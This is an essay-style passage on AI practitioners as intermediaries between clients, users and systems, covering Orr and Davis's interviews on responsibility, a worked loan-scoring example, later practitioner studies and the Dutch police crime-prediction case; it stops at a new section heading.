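# AI Experts as Intermediaries Between Producers, Users and Self-Developing Systems

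## Who AI experts are and what they stand between

AI experts, or practitioners, are people whose paid work includes designing, building, testing or adapting artificial intelligence (AI) systems inside an institution. Sociologists study them for their position as well as their skill. Experts take instructions from organisations that usually could not build the system themselves, and they hand the result to people who usually cannot inspect it. The system may also behave in ways that nobody specified. *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) reports that Australian practitioners, when asked who is responsible for what AI does, placed themselves between the bodies that set the terms, the people who use the product, and the product itself. This position raises questions about how much experts can change and how much they should answer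 for, which scholars asked about civil servants and engineers well before machine learning.

### Four parties to a loan decision

Suppose a bank wants a program to screen applications for personal loans. Its board wants fewer defaults, the head of lending has a budget and a deadline, and the legislature has forbidden banks to discriminate on certain grounds. All three are producers, meaning people or bodies that set the terms for building a system. The legislature counts as one even though none of its members has heard of the project.

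The experts are the team that has to turn the board's wish into something a computer can calculate, and the wish changes in the process. They must decide whether a bad loan is one on which the borrower falls ninety days behind or one that the bank has to write off. They must also decide what the model should learn about the people the bank refused, since the bank only knows how its own borrowers turned out. Then someone must choose the score at which the bank lends. If a repaid loan earns the bank 100 and a default costs it 900, lending breaks even when the probability of repayment is 0.9, since 0.9 × 100 equals 0.1 × 900. If the team also counts the later business that a satisfied borrower brings, and puts the total gain from a repaid loan at 300, the break-even point falls to 0.75. Every applicant whose estimated probability lies between those figures gets a loan on one reading of the board's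 wish and a refusal on the other, and the board may never learn that both readings were possible.

The users are the loan officers who see the score on a screen and the bank itself, which is a producer before release and a user afterwards. The fourth party is the system, which is listed because nobody's instructions fully determine what it does. Listing it does not imply that it has intentions. Oddly, the list omits the loan applicant, who is subject to the decision but does not set the terms or build or operate the system. This omission was perhaps inevitable in a scheme that starts from the expert's own surroundings.

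Real chains are often longer than this one. The bank may buy its screening program from a vendor, and the vendor may have adapted a general-purpose model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of that kind. Each later team of experts is then a user of the previous team's product, and knows less than that team about how it was made.

### A mixed occupation

Unlike medicine, AI work doesn't require a licence, and no single body can bar someone from practising. Researchers therefore tend to define AI experts by what they do. Orr and Davis include anyone whose professional work involves developing AI products and services. Their interviewees often worked, or had worked, in more than one of academia, government and business.

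At the bank, an engineer connects the model to the systems that hold customer records and keeps it running. A data scientist picks the variables, fits the model and tests it. An academic may have devised the method and may now advise the bank under a research grant. Larger companies also employ responsible-AI staff, who work to make products fair, safe or lawful, and frontier developers employ safety researchers, who study how a model might cause serious harm or slip out of human control. These people differ in what they see and what they have the power to do. The data scientist can run the model repeatedly but may never have met a loan officer. A responsible-AI specialist may read every customer complaint and still be unable to delay the launch. A finding about one of these occupations may not hold for the others, so in any study of "AI experts" it matters which of them the researcher talked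 to.

### Carrying, altering and connecting

The French sociologist Bruno Latour distinguished intermediaries from mediators. In his sense, an intermediary passes on meaning or force unchanged, so its output can be predicted from its input. A mediator changes what it carries, which makes its output hard to predict. In looser, ordinary usage, an intermediary is anyone who stands between other parties and connects them, and a mediator is an intermediary who alters what passes through. The ordinary usage is more convenient for describing AI experts because it leaves open how much they alter.

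Latour thought faithful transmission was rare and took extra work, so it needs explaining when it occurs. If he is right, an expert who says "I only implemented the requirements" has to explain how that was possible. The team that had to choose between 0.9 and 0.75 could not make this claim, because the requirement did not specify the number.

This kind of alteration is called translation. It means restating a goal, a rule or a model's output so that another group can act on it. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) reviews organisational research that splits translation into two phases. The translator first takes a practice out of its setting by putting it into words or another abstract form, then adapts the abstraction to the practices of the people who will receive it. In the bank, "good customers" becomes a column of ones and zeros, which eventually becomes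 a coloured bar on a loan officer's screen. Both steps require someone who knows the setting the idea came from and the setting it is going to.

A broker carries knowledge between groups that do not understand each other. Waardenburg traces the idea to the sociologist Ronald Burt, who in 1992 described the "structural hole", a gap between people who have no direct tie. The two sides can reach each other only through the broker in that gap. If only one data scientist talks to both the lending department and the programmers, each side depends on her account of the other. The broker loses this advantage once the two sides start talking directly.

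In the strict sense, a knowledge broker belongs to neither of the groups she connects. This excludes a developer who explains her own model and fits a liaison officer much better, though many writers on AI use the term more loosely. Brokers are also limited in what they can resolve. Waardenburg, following the management scholar Paul Carlile, distinguishes boundaries of grammar, meaning and politics. Differences of grammar need no broker, differences of meaning need one and a good broker can bridge them, but a broker cannot resolve political differences. If a lending department misreads a probability, a data scientist can solve the problem by explaining it. Explanation cannot settle a disagreement between the board and a consumer group about who deserves credit, because both may already understand the model perfectly.

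### Responsibility and accountability

A person or body is responsible for an outcome when the outcome, or a duty to prevent it, is rightly ascribed to them. They are accountable when they have to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Someone can easily be one without being the other. A data scientist who noticed a flaw and kept quiet is responsible for some of the harm even if no one asks her about it. The bank's head of compliance may have to account to a regulator for a model he never worked on.

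Responsibility is hard to assign when many people each contributed a part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. The bank's model might reject nearly everyone from one district after an engineer added postcodes because they improved accuracy, a colleague used the records of a branch that lent harshly, a manager shortened the testing, and a compliance officer approved a summary that mentioned none of this. Each step looks defensible, or nearly so, on its own.

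A responsibility gap, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), would arise if a learning system caused harm that no human could have foreseen or controlled enough to answer for. There would then be no candidate for blame, rather than too many as in the problem of many hands. Philosophers dispute whether such cases occur.

### From written rules to trained ones

Loans also show how the expert's work has changed. Hoy and Van Hofwegen (2024) mention approving loans by fixed rules as a suitable job for an expert system, the kind of program that much commercial AI was built around in the 1980s. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explained the term as covering programs that use substantial knowledge of a particular field to solve problems. Fox, in *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, considered the central feature to be that the program held this knowledge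 as explicit facts and rules, whereas earlier programs had used abstract numbers or algorithms. A bank's program might have a rule to refuse any applicant who has missed two payments in the past year and has no guarantor.

A specialist called a knowledge engineer had to get the rules from the people who knew them. Textbooks seldom sufficed, according to *Eliciting Expertise*, either because the documentation did not exist or because real expertise comes from practice, so the engineer worked with a practising expert. *Case research on knowledge acquisition* describes one popular routine, in which the engineer interviewed the expert, wrote the answers into the program as rules and brought the program back. The expert then criticised it and helped to correct it, and they repeated the sessions until it performed satisfactorily.

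The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed these engineers at work. In *Engineering Knowledge*, Forsythe (1993) argued that acquiring knowledge is a complex process of interpretation and translation, and an anthropologist would not be surprised that it delayed projects. The engineers agreed that there was a bottleneck, but they thought the task was conceptually simple and blamed the long face-to-face interviews. They hoped to avoid the inexactness of these interviews by automating them. In Latour's terms, the engineers saw themselves as intermediaries, while Forsythe saw them as mediators who did not realize it. She also argued that what they overlooked was reflected in the finished technology.

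*Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989), an earlier paper from Stanford, had already reported pitfalls in how engineers interviewed experts and how they conceived the task. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a university course, lists Forsythe's complaints. Engineers relied on interviews and did not watch the work itself, most systems drew on one expert whom the builders treated as representative of the whole field, and the systems missed tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. For example, a lender may say that she goes by income and repayment history, when a week of observation would show that she also telephones employers. A program based only on her interview would omit those calls.

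Roy partly defends the engineers. He argues that their narrow idea of knowledge came largely from their tools, since people who can store knowledge only as formal rules will come to think of it as formal rules. If he is right, the fault lies in the engineers' software rather than their philosophy, but this does not refute Forsythe's main point, and Roy himself accepts that extraction omits and mistranslates knowledge. Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a volume of essays published after her death in 1997, also examines the assumptions that designers make about users.

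A builder of learning systems does not write the rules. She chooses the data, an objective, which is a numerical measure of success, and a training procedure that adjusts the model until it scores well on that measure. Logistic regression, a common method for predicting whether a borrower will repay, shows the steps. The model gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the weighted facts into a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability of repayment:

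*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The *x*s are facts such as income or missed payments, and the *b*s are the weights, with *b*₀ as the starting level. Training begins with arbitrary weights. For each past loan, the procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If a borrower repaid, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave repayment a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if it gave 0.2. The procedure adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty over all the loans, and repeats this until it can lower the total no further. The final weights are the rules, which the procedure found without any lender stating them.

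People still make judgements in this work, but at other points, such as when they set the ninety-day definition or choose which branches' records to use. In *Pixels and Weights*, an ethnography of computer-vision laboratories, Engdahl follows researchers as they build models and the benchmark datasets for measuring those models, much as Forsythe followed the interviews.

The answer an expert can give a refused applicant who asks why does change. The knowledge engineer could point to a rule, name the lender who had supplied it and ask her for the reason. The data scientist can point to a weight, such as −0.7 for a missed payment, which roughly halves the odds of repayment, but nobody proposed that figure, so there is nobody to ask for the reason behind it. It may reflect how people in financial trouble behave, or one branch's habit of recording late payments that other branches let pass, and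 the expert can't tell which from the weight alone.

In a large neural network, which stacks many layers of such weighted sums, it is not even possible to point to the weights responsible for a result, because it depends on millions or billions of them together. Waardenburg notes that disclosing the entire training set would still not make it easy to say how such a system reached its output, and concludes that brokers of machine-learning output cannot, by definition, understand how it arose. That conclusion is too strong for learning systems in general, since the Dutch police model at the centre of her own study used logistic regression, whose weights a trained person can read. Rule-based programs were not always transparent either, because a few thousand interacting rules could produce results that surprised the people who had written them. The contrast is strongest between a small rule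 base and a large network, and many systems in use fall somewhere between.

Builders of learning systems know things that the knowledge engineer often did not. They commonly train a model on about 80 per cent of the labelled records and test it on the rest to measure how often it errs on new cases, and whether it errs more often for one group of applicants than for another. These error rates describe groups of applicants, so they do not explain why the woman at the counter was refused. An expert who has to translate an error rate into a reason for her refusal is adding something the model did not supply.

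### Four accounts of the expert's position

The practitioners in Orr and Davis's study describe themselves as mediators who keep part of the responsibility for AI and pass on the rest. A second account describes experts as translators who gain influence because the people relying on their translations cannot check them. A third describes them as employees with little say over what gets built. In the last account, experts pass responsibility to the next person or machine in the chain.

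These accounts disagree on three questions. The first is whether the systems really develop beyond their makers' control. An expert who disclaims an outcome may be reporting a fact if they do, but otherwise the disclaimer looks more like an excuse. The second is whether experts can influence the boards, clients and legislators above them. The answer affects whether employees are as powerless as some accounts suggest, and how much responsibility experts can fairly decline. The third is whether anyone can trace responsibility to particular people when so many are involved.

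## Experts as mediators who share out responsibility

The description of AI experts as mediators comes largely from the experts themselves. Orr and Davis interviewed twenty-one practitioners in Australia about how they attribute ethical responsibility for the systems they build. Seven worked mainly in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in private companies. Their projects included government chatbots, software for monitoring financial brokers, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The interviews lasted 31 to 83 minutes, averaging 48, and sixteen were face to face.

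The interviewers asked about the routine of a project from beginning to end, then about how fairness and ethics came into it. They also asked about ethical problems in AI generally. Many participants were reluctant to give details of their own systems, but the general questions let them speak freely about what they had seen in the industry. Orr and Davis deliberately left "ethics" undefined because they wanted to know what practitioners themselves count as an ethical matter. But a data scientist who regards the ninety-day definition of a bad loan as a technical detail has no reason to mention it in a conversation about ethics, so the study could easily miss such choices.

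Orr and Davis drew up preliminary themes separately and then agreed on a common set. Orr used it to code all the transcripts, and Davis checked sample passages from each theme and found nothing to dispute. This makes it less likely that the pattern they report comes only from one reader's interpretation.

### Who sets the terms

Orr and Davis call the pattern "ethical dispersion". Powerful bodies set a system's parameters, practitioners turn them into working hardware and software, and users and machines then produce results with the product that nobody can fully predict. Participants assigned some responsibility to each of these parties and kept some for themselves.

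Participants, whom the paper identifies only by number and sector, treated legislators as the baseline among the bodies that set parameters. R13, who worked in the public sector, said an organisation first asks whether a use of data is legal, and that whether it is ethical is "nice to think about" but too nebulous to come first. R16, from a private company, also started with the law but called it a minimum, and said the team then had to decide whether a lawful use was appropriate. R19, also from the private sector, said regulation lets chief executives act on a moral view without having to defend it to shareholders.

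Orr and Davis read these remarks as shifting responsibility from individuals and organisations to the law. That seems right for R13, but R19 describes an executive who may already want to behave well and needs protection from investors. The law makes it easier for such an executive to take responsibility, which is nearly the opposite of shifting it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an empirical study of developers from the same period, supports both readings. Developers typically treated responsibility as a matter of finance, customer relations or law, but regulation also made them more aware of ethical issues.

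Legal rules for AI were often loose, so participants also relied on their organisations' norms. R6, who worked on autonomous weapons, appealed to just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when states may fight and whom they may kill. R6's organisation had adopted it as part of its own philosophy. R18 described a "highly, highly ethical company" whose motto drives the operation, but could not remember what the letters of the motto stood for. R18 therefore could not use the motto to choose between designs, but drew from it confidence that the company's products would be ethical because the company was.

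Clients were the remaining source of parameters. Orr and Davis use the word for anyone who commissions and oversees a project without doing the technical work, including paying customers, senior executives and funders of academic research. R16 would advise a client and refuse to break the law, but said that "ultimately, it's up to the client". Academics have more freedom than the others but still felt some pressure from clients. R7 welcomed corporate research money but warned that one has to be careful about its terms and where the results will end up.

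In an example from R19, executives tell data scientists to maximise profit or clicks but give no moral guidance, so the data scientists follow whatever ethical framework they think applies. The company's advertisements then end up on a neo-Nazi website because its visitors click on them so often. Nobody wanted this, but the executives who could have forbidden it hadn't thought of it, and the data scientists hadn't been told to look for it.

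### Being told what to do but not how

R5, an academic, said that there is always someone telling you "what to do, not how to do it". Orr and Davis explain this remark by two imbalances. The clients, executives and legislators who commission the work have the power to decide what a system is for, while practitioners have the technical knowledge to make it.

The position that participants described depends on imbalances in both knowledge and power. If the bank's board understood machine learning as well as its data scientist does, it could dictate every step, and she would only be carrying out orders. If she had the board's power as well as her own knowledge, she could decide whom the bank should lend to and why. Instead, the board sets the purpose, and she has to choose how to achieve it because nobody above her knows enough to do so. Orr and Davis call practitioners in this position "constrained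 autonomous agents".

The participants held producers responsible for the mandate and themselves for the technical work of carrying it out. R13 admitted that practitioners often make trade-offs "naively" and in line with their own experience, without understanding what these mean for other people. R13 added that even a full assessment doesn't make them impartial. Others described the pressures more bluntly, such as R1, who had "only got the afternoon" to make something a bit better and would not spend a week on it.

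Orr and Davis regard this autonomy as unavoidable, since practitioners can't seek approval for decisions that only they fully understand. But participants also kept people without technical training out of such decisions. R21 said accountability doesn't come up with clients because they "don't understand what they don't understand".

### A mandate that two models satisfy

Suppose the bank's board gives its team a more exact mandate. The team must approve 600 of the next 1,000 applicants, and no more than 3 per cent of those loans may default. Half the applicants are long-term residents and half are recent immigrants. The data scientist builds two models. Model A relies heavily on the length of a person's credit history, which is short for anyone who has just arrived. Model B gives more weight to rent and electricity payments. Neither model uses immigration status. Assume that both are lawful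 and that their forecasts prove correct.

| | Settled residents approved (of 500) | Recent immigrants approved (of 500) | Total approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 (80%) | 200 (40%) | 600 | 18 (3%) |
| Model B | 320 (64%) | 280 (56%) | 600 | 18 (3%) |

Either model meets the board's request exactly, but at least 160 applicants get a different answer depending on which one is used. At least 80 settled residents receive a loan under Model A and a refusal under Model B, and the reverse is true for at least 80 immigrants.

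If someone challenges the data scientist about Model A, she can truthfully reply that she followed the board's instructions. Those instructions explain why the bank made 600 loans, but not why immigrants received 200 of them rather than 280, because the instructions allow either number. The loan officers can't explain it either, since they work with whichever score appears on their screens. This part of the outcome depends on the person who picked the model, and Orr and Davis's participants said they could not escape this kind of responsibility.

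A stricter mandate would reduce her discretion without removing it. Suppose the board adds that neither group's approval rate may fall below four fifths of the other's. Model A fails, because 40 per cent is half of 80 per cent, while Model B passes, because 56 per cent is 87.5 per cent of 64 per cent. But any model that gives immigrants between 267 and 333 of the 600 loans would also pass, so she could still choose an approval rate for them anywhere from about 53 to about 67 per cent. To take that decision away from her, the board would have to set the number of loans for immigrants itself, and she would still decide which immigrants got them.

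Responsibility also depends on how much time the data scientist has. If she has only an afternoon, she may stop at Model A because it meets the mandate, and never learn that Model B was possible. It would then be odd to blame her for preferring A to B. One might still blame her for not looking further, or blame her manager for giving her so little time.

The example also shows that Orr and Davis overstate how far technical knowledge makes practitioners' autonomy unavoidable. Building Model B takes expertise, but any board member who can read percentages could choose between the rows of the table if someone showed it to her. The practitioner's discretion therefore comes partly from knowing how to build the models and partly from merely not having reported that there was a choice.

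### After release

Participants thought that part of the responsibility passed to users once a product left their hands. One of their two reasons was that users have values of their own and will abandon systems that offend them. R17 expected untrustworthy companies to end up in court or lose their public, but added "or you would hope". This market pressure is weaker in a case like the bank's, because the bank is the user and has no complaint about Model A. An immigrant whom the bank has refused can't punish it by taking her business elsewhere, since the bank has already turned that business down.

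The other reason was that users act for themselves. R20 described the company as a technology provider and compared it to a gun maker, which supplies the weapon but doesn't fire it. Orr and Davis point out that sociologists of technology have long criticised this argument. It fits lending particularly badly, because the person who chooses between Model A and Model B helps decide who is refused a loan, whereas a gun maker doesn't decide who is shot.

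Developers in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* left the main responsibility to the user, however responsibly they themselves behaved. They also believed that end users lacked the technical skill to benefit from details of how a system works. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because users who can't make sense of information about a system are poorly placed to take the main responsibility for what it does. The developers did feel personally responsible where a system could cause physical harm, which suggests that they passed responsibility on more readily when the harm was less visible.

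Orr and Davis also report that participants "recognized machines as responsible parties", because learning systems change in ways that their makers do not foresee. The quotations they offer do not fully support this claim. R5 imagined having to explain a medical error that killed a patient. R5 would say that the team had done a safety analysis but missed the fault because the system was so complicated, and that accidents sometimes happen. This would excuse the team, but R5 did not blame the machine. R13 worried that a system meant to outperform humans might make things worse, and concluded that designers have to be aware of this possibility. R13 also blamed Facebook's privacy violations on the company's desire for clicks and advertising, so here too the fault lay with people.

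These participants say that the makers could not foresee everything, or did not think about it. None of them says that a machine is to blame, and R5 said elsewhere in the interview that there isn't really such a thing as an autonomous agent, since the system always includes people. A safer summary of the quoted evidence would be that participants cited the machine's unpredictability as a limit on their own responsibility. Interviews about responsibility can't show whether trained systems really are that unpredictable.

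### Materialized action

This difference matters because of the study's theory, which Orr and Davis take from Schraube's *Technology as Materialized Action and Its Ambivalences* (2009). Schraube argued against the widespread view that technical products are unproblematic means to an end. He proposed understanding technology as "materialized action", meaning human action that has taken material form and can then have effects of its own.

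Davis had explained the idea in a 2012 essay on The Society Pages, using roads as an example. People build roads because they need to work, trade and meet one another across a large area, and the asphalt, signs and bridges give those needs a physical form. The psychologist Klaus Holzkamp called this objectification. Schraube found the concept incomplete because it ignores what things do to people. Once the road exists, families can live in distant suburbs and shop in yet another place, but they also need a car or a bus pass. A road can also have effects that nobody planned, and Schraube thought that such effects of made things are often the decisive ones.

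Schraube drew on actor-network theory, which Latour helped to found, to describe how things affect people. The theory describes people and things in the same terms, as participants in a network who shape one another. An actor-network account of the bank would follow the board, the data scientist, Model A and the screen on the loan officer's desk, without assuming that the humans play a special role. Describing the network this way does not commit anyone to blaming software. According to Davis, however, the approach fails to recognise that all technology has a human root and that people are responsible for creating and using it. Schraube's concept of materialized action restores this asymmetry between people and things. Things can have great and surprising power, but people remain responsible for what those things do. In the bank, an investigator following Schraube's approach would ask who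 decided that the length of a credit history should count so heavily.

Orr and Davis conclude that their findings support this theory. In one respect they do, because practitioners described systems that embodied their clients' aims and their own judgement, yet still surprised them. But actor-network theory also predicts this. The two theories differ over the special responsibility of humans, and on this point the findings contradict Schraube if participants really did treat machines as responsible parties. If the narrower reading of the quotations is correct, participants were talking about the limits of human foresight, and the conflict largely disappears.

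Interviews probably could not confirm the asymmetry. Practitioners' beliefs about who is responsible don't settle who is, just as a survey of drivers would not settle who is to blame for accidents. Orr and Davis acknowledge that they assume the asymmetry from the start. They also use it to judge participants' answers, for instance when they call the comparison with guns "antithetical" to Schraube's approach. Materialized action is better understood as the standard they bring to the interviews than as something the interviews support.

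The theory is also in slight tension with their conclusion that AI ethics "cannot be individually located". Schraube's approach, as they present it, leads them to ask which humans are responsible, how, and under what circumstances. Naming a whole network is compatible with this question, since several people can share responsibility for one outcome, but it doesn't fully answer it. In the loan example, a full answer would also say that the board is responsible for the 600 and the data scientist for the 200.

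### How far the interviews can be trusted

Orr and Davis collected practitioners' accounts of their work but did not observe it. Forsythe's study of knowledge engineers shows why this matters. The engineers described a task as simple, but she saw them struggle to interpret it. A practitioner who says that clients set the priorities may be right, or may have forgotten persuading the clients to adopt them. Orr and Davis also acknowledge that their study includes no clients, legislators or users. R21's claim that clients don't understand the technology is therefore only the practitioner's account, and clients might say that nobody offered to explain it.

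The people who agreed to take part probably differ from those who refused. All twenty-one participants described ethics as critical to their work, which is probably not true of every AI practitioner in Australia. About three quarters of the participants were men and about 85 per cent were white. Orr and Davis removed gender and race from the quotations to protect the few women and members of minorities, so readers can't check whether these participants answered differently.

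The paper also doesn't report how many participants held each view. It quotes or describes eleven of the twenty-one, of whom six come from private companies, four from universities and only one, R13, from the public sector. R13's remarks appear four times, in support of quite different parts of the argument. The other six public-sector practitioners may not have disagreed, but a reader can't tell from the paper what they thought. With seven participants from each sector, a reader would expect the findings to compare the three groups, but they hardly do.

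Another limitation is that the interviews predate the wide use of general-purpose language models, since Orr and Davis submitted the paper in September 2019. Many practitioners now adapt another company's model and know less than its developer about why it behaves as it does, so the imbalance of knowledge that made R21 so confident now also puts practitioners like R21 at a disadvantage.

### Later interviews

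Several later studies asked similar questions of other people. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and 27 in 2023, after it. Thirteen people took part in both years. Half of the participants lived in the United States and 14 per cent in India. As in Australia, about three quarters were men.

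When Anthis and colleagues asked about difficult trade-offs, such as the one between fairness and predictive accuracy, these participants also consistently thought that other people and other institutions should decide. Marco held a senior position in AI policy, yet he described his role as informing the groups that would eventually choose. Diana expected companies to recruit people from outside the field to make such decisions. If policy advisers, engineers and managers all leave the choice to others, it's quite possible that nobody makes it deliberately. In the loan example, the bank would then use Model A because it was ready first.

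One exception was Erik, whose company was offered a government contract to automate a university's scholarship decisions. He said that he blocked the project and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad idea. R16 would presumably have given the same advice but left the decision to the client. This is only Erik's own account, but it suggests that practitioners differ in how much they think a client's wishes bind them.

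Participants most often placed responsibility for problems such as bias on the data, which is not on Orr and Davis's list. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, said in 2021 that nobody has full accountability, because people keep building on top of other people's work. Two years later he said that a computer is only as biased as the data it receives. Data are an odd thing to hold responsible, since they are neither a person nor an institution. If the bank trains its model on the records of a branch that lent harshly, someone made those lending decisions and someone else chose the branch. Manish, another participant, made a similar complaint about his fellow developers, who he thought should not close their eyes and say "data in, data out".

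Another participant, Divya, first said that responsibility doesn't lie with any specific group, then argued that only developers know the data pipeline well enough to get rid of bias. Here the imbalance of knowledge is a reason for practitioners to accept a duty, whereas for R21 it was a reason why accountability never came up. Since the imbalance is the same in both cases, it can't by itself explain whether practitioners take on responsibility or hand it over.

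Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, interviewed a wider range of people, including some in parliaments, think tanks and non-governmental organisations as well as in companies and research institutions. Their sample therefore partly covers the producers whom the Australian study left out. They asked about forward-looking responsibility, the obligation to bring something about, in this case safe and democratic AI development. Respondents differed, but in many of their answers, influence was an important basis for assigning the obligation. Several also thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require.

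A principle of this kind gives constrained autonomy a more definite moral meaning. The board has influence over the mandate, so it should make sure the mandate is decent. The data scientist has influence over the choice of model, so she should find out whether something like Model B exists and tell the board. Her lack of power over the mandate limits her responsibility but does not remove it. The principle works less well for someone who could have had influence but deliberately avoided it, such as an executive who prefers not to see the table.

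In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) found a pattern close to the Australian one in a very different setting. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems for detecting human trafficking or supporting its victims. Most studies of practitioners look at commercial technology companies, where the pursuit of profit could explain much of how practitioners behave. Nearly all the participants in this study shared a serious moral purpose, but some still placed responsibility on others. A developer identified as L argued that ethics is a matter for the "applicator" of a technology, because its creator can't know how people will apply it. E, who worked on investigations, expected the courts to decide after several layers of validation.

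Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish such cases from "constrained action", in which people reach an ethical judgement but lack the means to act on it. D, who was building a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, believed doing it responsibly meant spending a long time with the people it would affect. D's fellowship provided no resources, connections or mandate for this, and D gradually lost motivation. L and D might both say the matter was not up to them, but L thought the ethical question belonged to somebody else, while D accepted it and could not act on the answer. Orr and Davis's account of clients and deadlines fits D much better than L.

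Other participants had more freedom and used it. A team that included B, a researcher, was developing a screening tool for workers and considered adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline practitioners were in favour, but the team decided that photographs carried too much risk of harm to the workers and left them out. N's organisation built a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, a button for leaving quickly, and sessions that reset after two hours of inactivity. N and B tried to anticipate the dangers of use in the design rather than leave them to the user, which someone who takes L's view has no reason to do.

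Like the earlier studies, this one relies on interviews, but it exposes a difficulty with asking practitioners how they distribute responsibility. Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked A, who was involved in data-driven trafficking investigations, whether demographic indicators could contribute to profiling by nationality or race. A had little to add and apologised. K, who built tools for police and border agencies, raised worries about biased training data and surveillance that A hardly mentioned. K and A worked towards similar ends, so the mandate alone can't explain the difference, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that K's academic background may have contributed. A did not seem to have recognised racial profiling as a problem that anyone had to take responsibility for, and so was not handing that responsibility to a client, a user or a machine.

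## Experts as translators who gain influence over users

Orr and Davis's practitioners talked mostly about the clients, executives and laws above them. A second account of the expert's position focuses on users, who have to act on a model's output and rely on an expert to explain it. The expert decides what to pass on, and users may end up following the expert rather than the model.

In 2020 the management scholars Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin wrote about "algorithmic brokers", people who explain algorithmic systems to the workers who use them. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, gave one of the first detailed accounts of such brokers at work. From October 2016 to April 2019, they studied an intelligence department of about fifteen people at a police station in a large Dutch city. One of them spent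 565 hours observing the department and eventually helped show new colleagues how to use the software. The study also draws on 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, police managers and patrol officers.

### A crime map that needed explaining

The Dutch police developed the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to help managers decide where and when to send patrols. Their data scientists divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. They used logistic regression, the same method as in the loan example, to estimate how likely each square was to see a burglary, a car theft or another common crime. Of the model's 47 variables, 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 described the population, such as the average house price. The software then drew a map and coloured the squares whose probability passed a threshold, using darker colours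 for higher probabilities.

The data scientists worked in a different building and rarely spoke to the police managers who were supposed to use the map. The managers had little interest in learning about it, and one told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." This left a role for the intelligence officers, who until then had searched police databases on request, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. After a trial in 2015, evaluators from the police academy proposed that these officers should update the predictions, add information to them and explain why CAS had made them. The data scientists agreed, but one said the officers did not need to interpret the model's parameters because "they just get the maps".

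### From messenger to curator

Waardenburg and colleagues call the officers' first role that of a messenger. CAS made predictions for four-hour blocks, and the officers had to check all 42 blocks in a week for four types of crime. This took 168 selections from a drop-down menu and produced a long Word document with entries such as burglary, Monday, 12:00 to 16:00, and the name of a neighbourhood. The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true. One officer, Eva (all names are pseudonyms), assumed the managers knew what was behind the predictions. In one management meeting she admitted that she was struggling to interpret CAS and had decided to take it "at face value", so she presented the full list. The managers could not interpret it either. One of them, Rudy, said they were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad.

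The officers then tried to become interpreters, which meant learning about both the model and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction, but received a list of variables that didn't show which ones mattered for a particular square. So they looked for reasons in the police records, for example to explain why CAS so often predicted morning burglaries. People who come home to a burgled house usually can't say when the burglary happened, so the police report gives a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers worked out that CAS apparently used only the start of this period.

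Suppose, for example, that two burglaries each happened at an unknown time between 08:00 and 18:00, and a third between 13:00 and 15:00. If the program counts only starting times, the morning looks riskiest, with two burglaries in the block from 08:00 to 12:00 and one in the block from 12:00 to 16:00. If it spreads each burglary evenly over its period, the early afternoon looks riskiest, with 0.8 burglaries in the first block, 1.8 in the second and 0.4 in the third.

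When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. This was an odd reply, because criminologists had been using aoristic analysis, which spreads each crime over the times when it could have happened, since the 1990s. Another officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car burglaries in areas where cars weren't allowed. Dennis, the lead developer, answered that the location really was a parking area.

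The officers had more success learning about police work. They printed out predictions and asked patrol officers what was going on in the places on the map. Managers told them to provide as little as possible, so they cut the list from an average of 28 time blocks to five, and from 56 locations to two. They added details such as outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, or the names of people who had committed crimes in the area before. They also deleted burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. This removes much of the point of having a model, because anyone with access to the database can look up last week's burglaries.

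Burglaries at the station fell by 47 per cent in a year, which won it a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, though Waardenburg and colleagues caution that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime. The managers now set aside about twenty minutes at the start of their regular meetings for the intelligence officers' advice.

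By then the officers had largely lost faith in CAS, and they became what Waardenburg and colleagues call curators. They had their local IT desk build an Excel tool for storing and labelling police reports. The tool calculated the times of past crimes from a weighted average of the reported periods. It made no predictions, but the officers could see how it arrived at its figures. Wendy, one of the officers, said that they now spotted a problem themselves and then checked CAS to see whether its predictions matched.

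The officers noticed that managers looked at their phones during the explanations and then followed the recommendations anyway. They cut their presentation to a single slide with advice such as testing road users for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain locations, without saying where the advice came from. The head of the intelligence department wanted to keep managers from choosing the tools, and the managers never noticed that the officers had replaced the predictions.

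Wendy said that the department now had "a seat at the table". The officers had become influential because they were the only people who dealt regularly with both the predictions and the managers. They kept this influence even after they had mostly stopped passing on the predictions.

### Why the officers stopped translating

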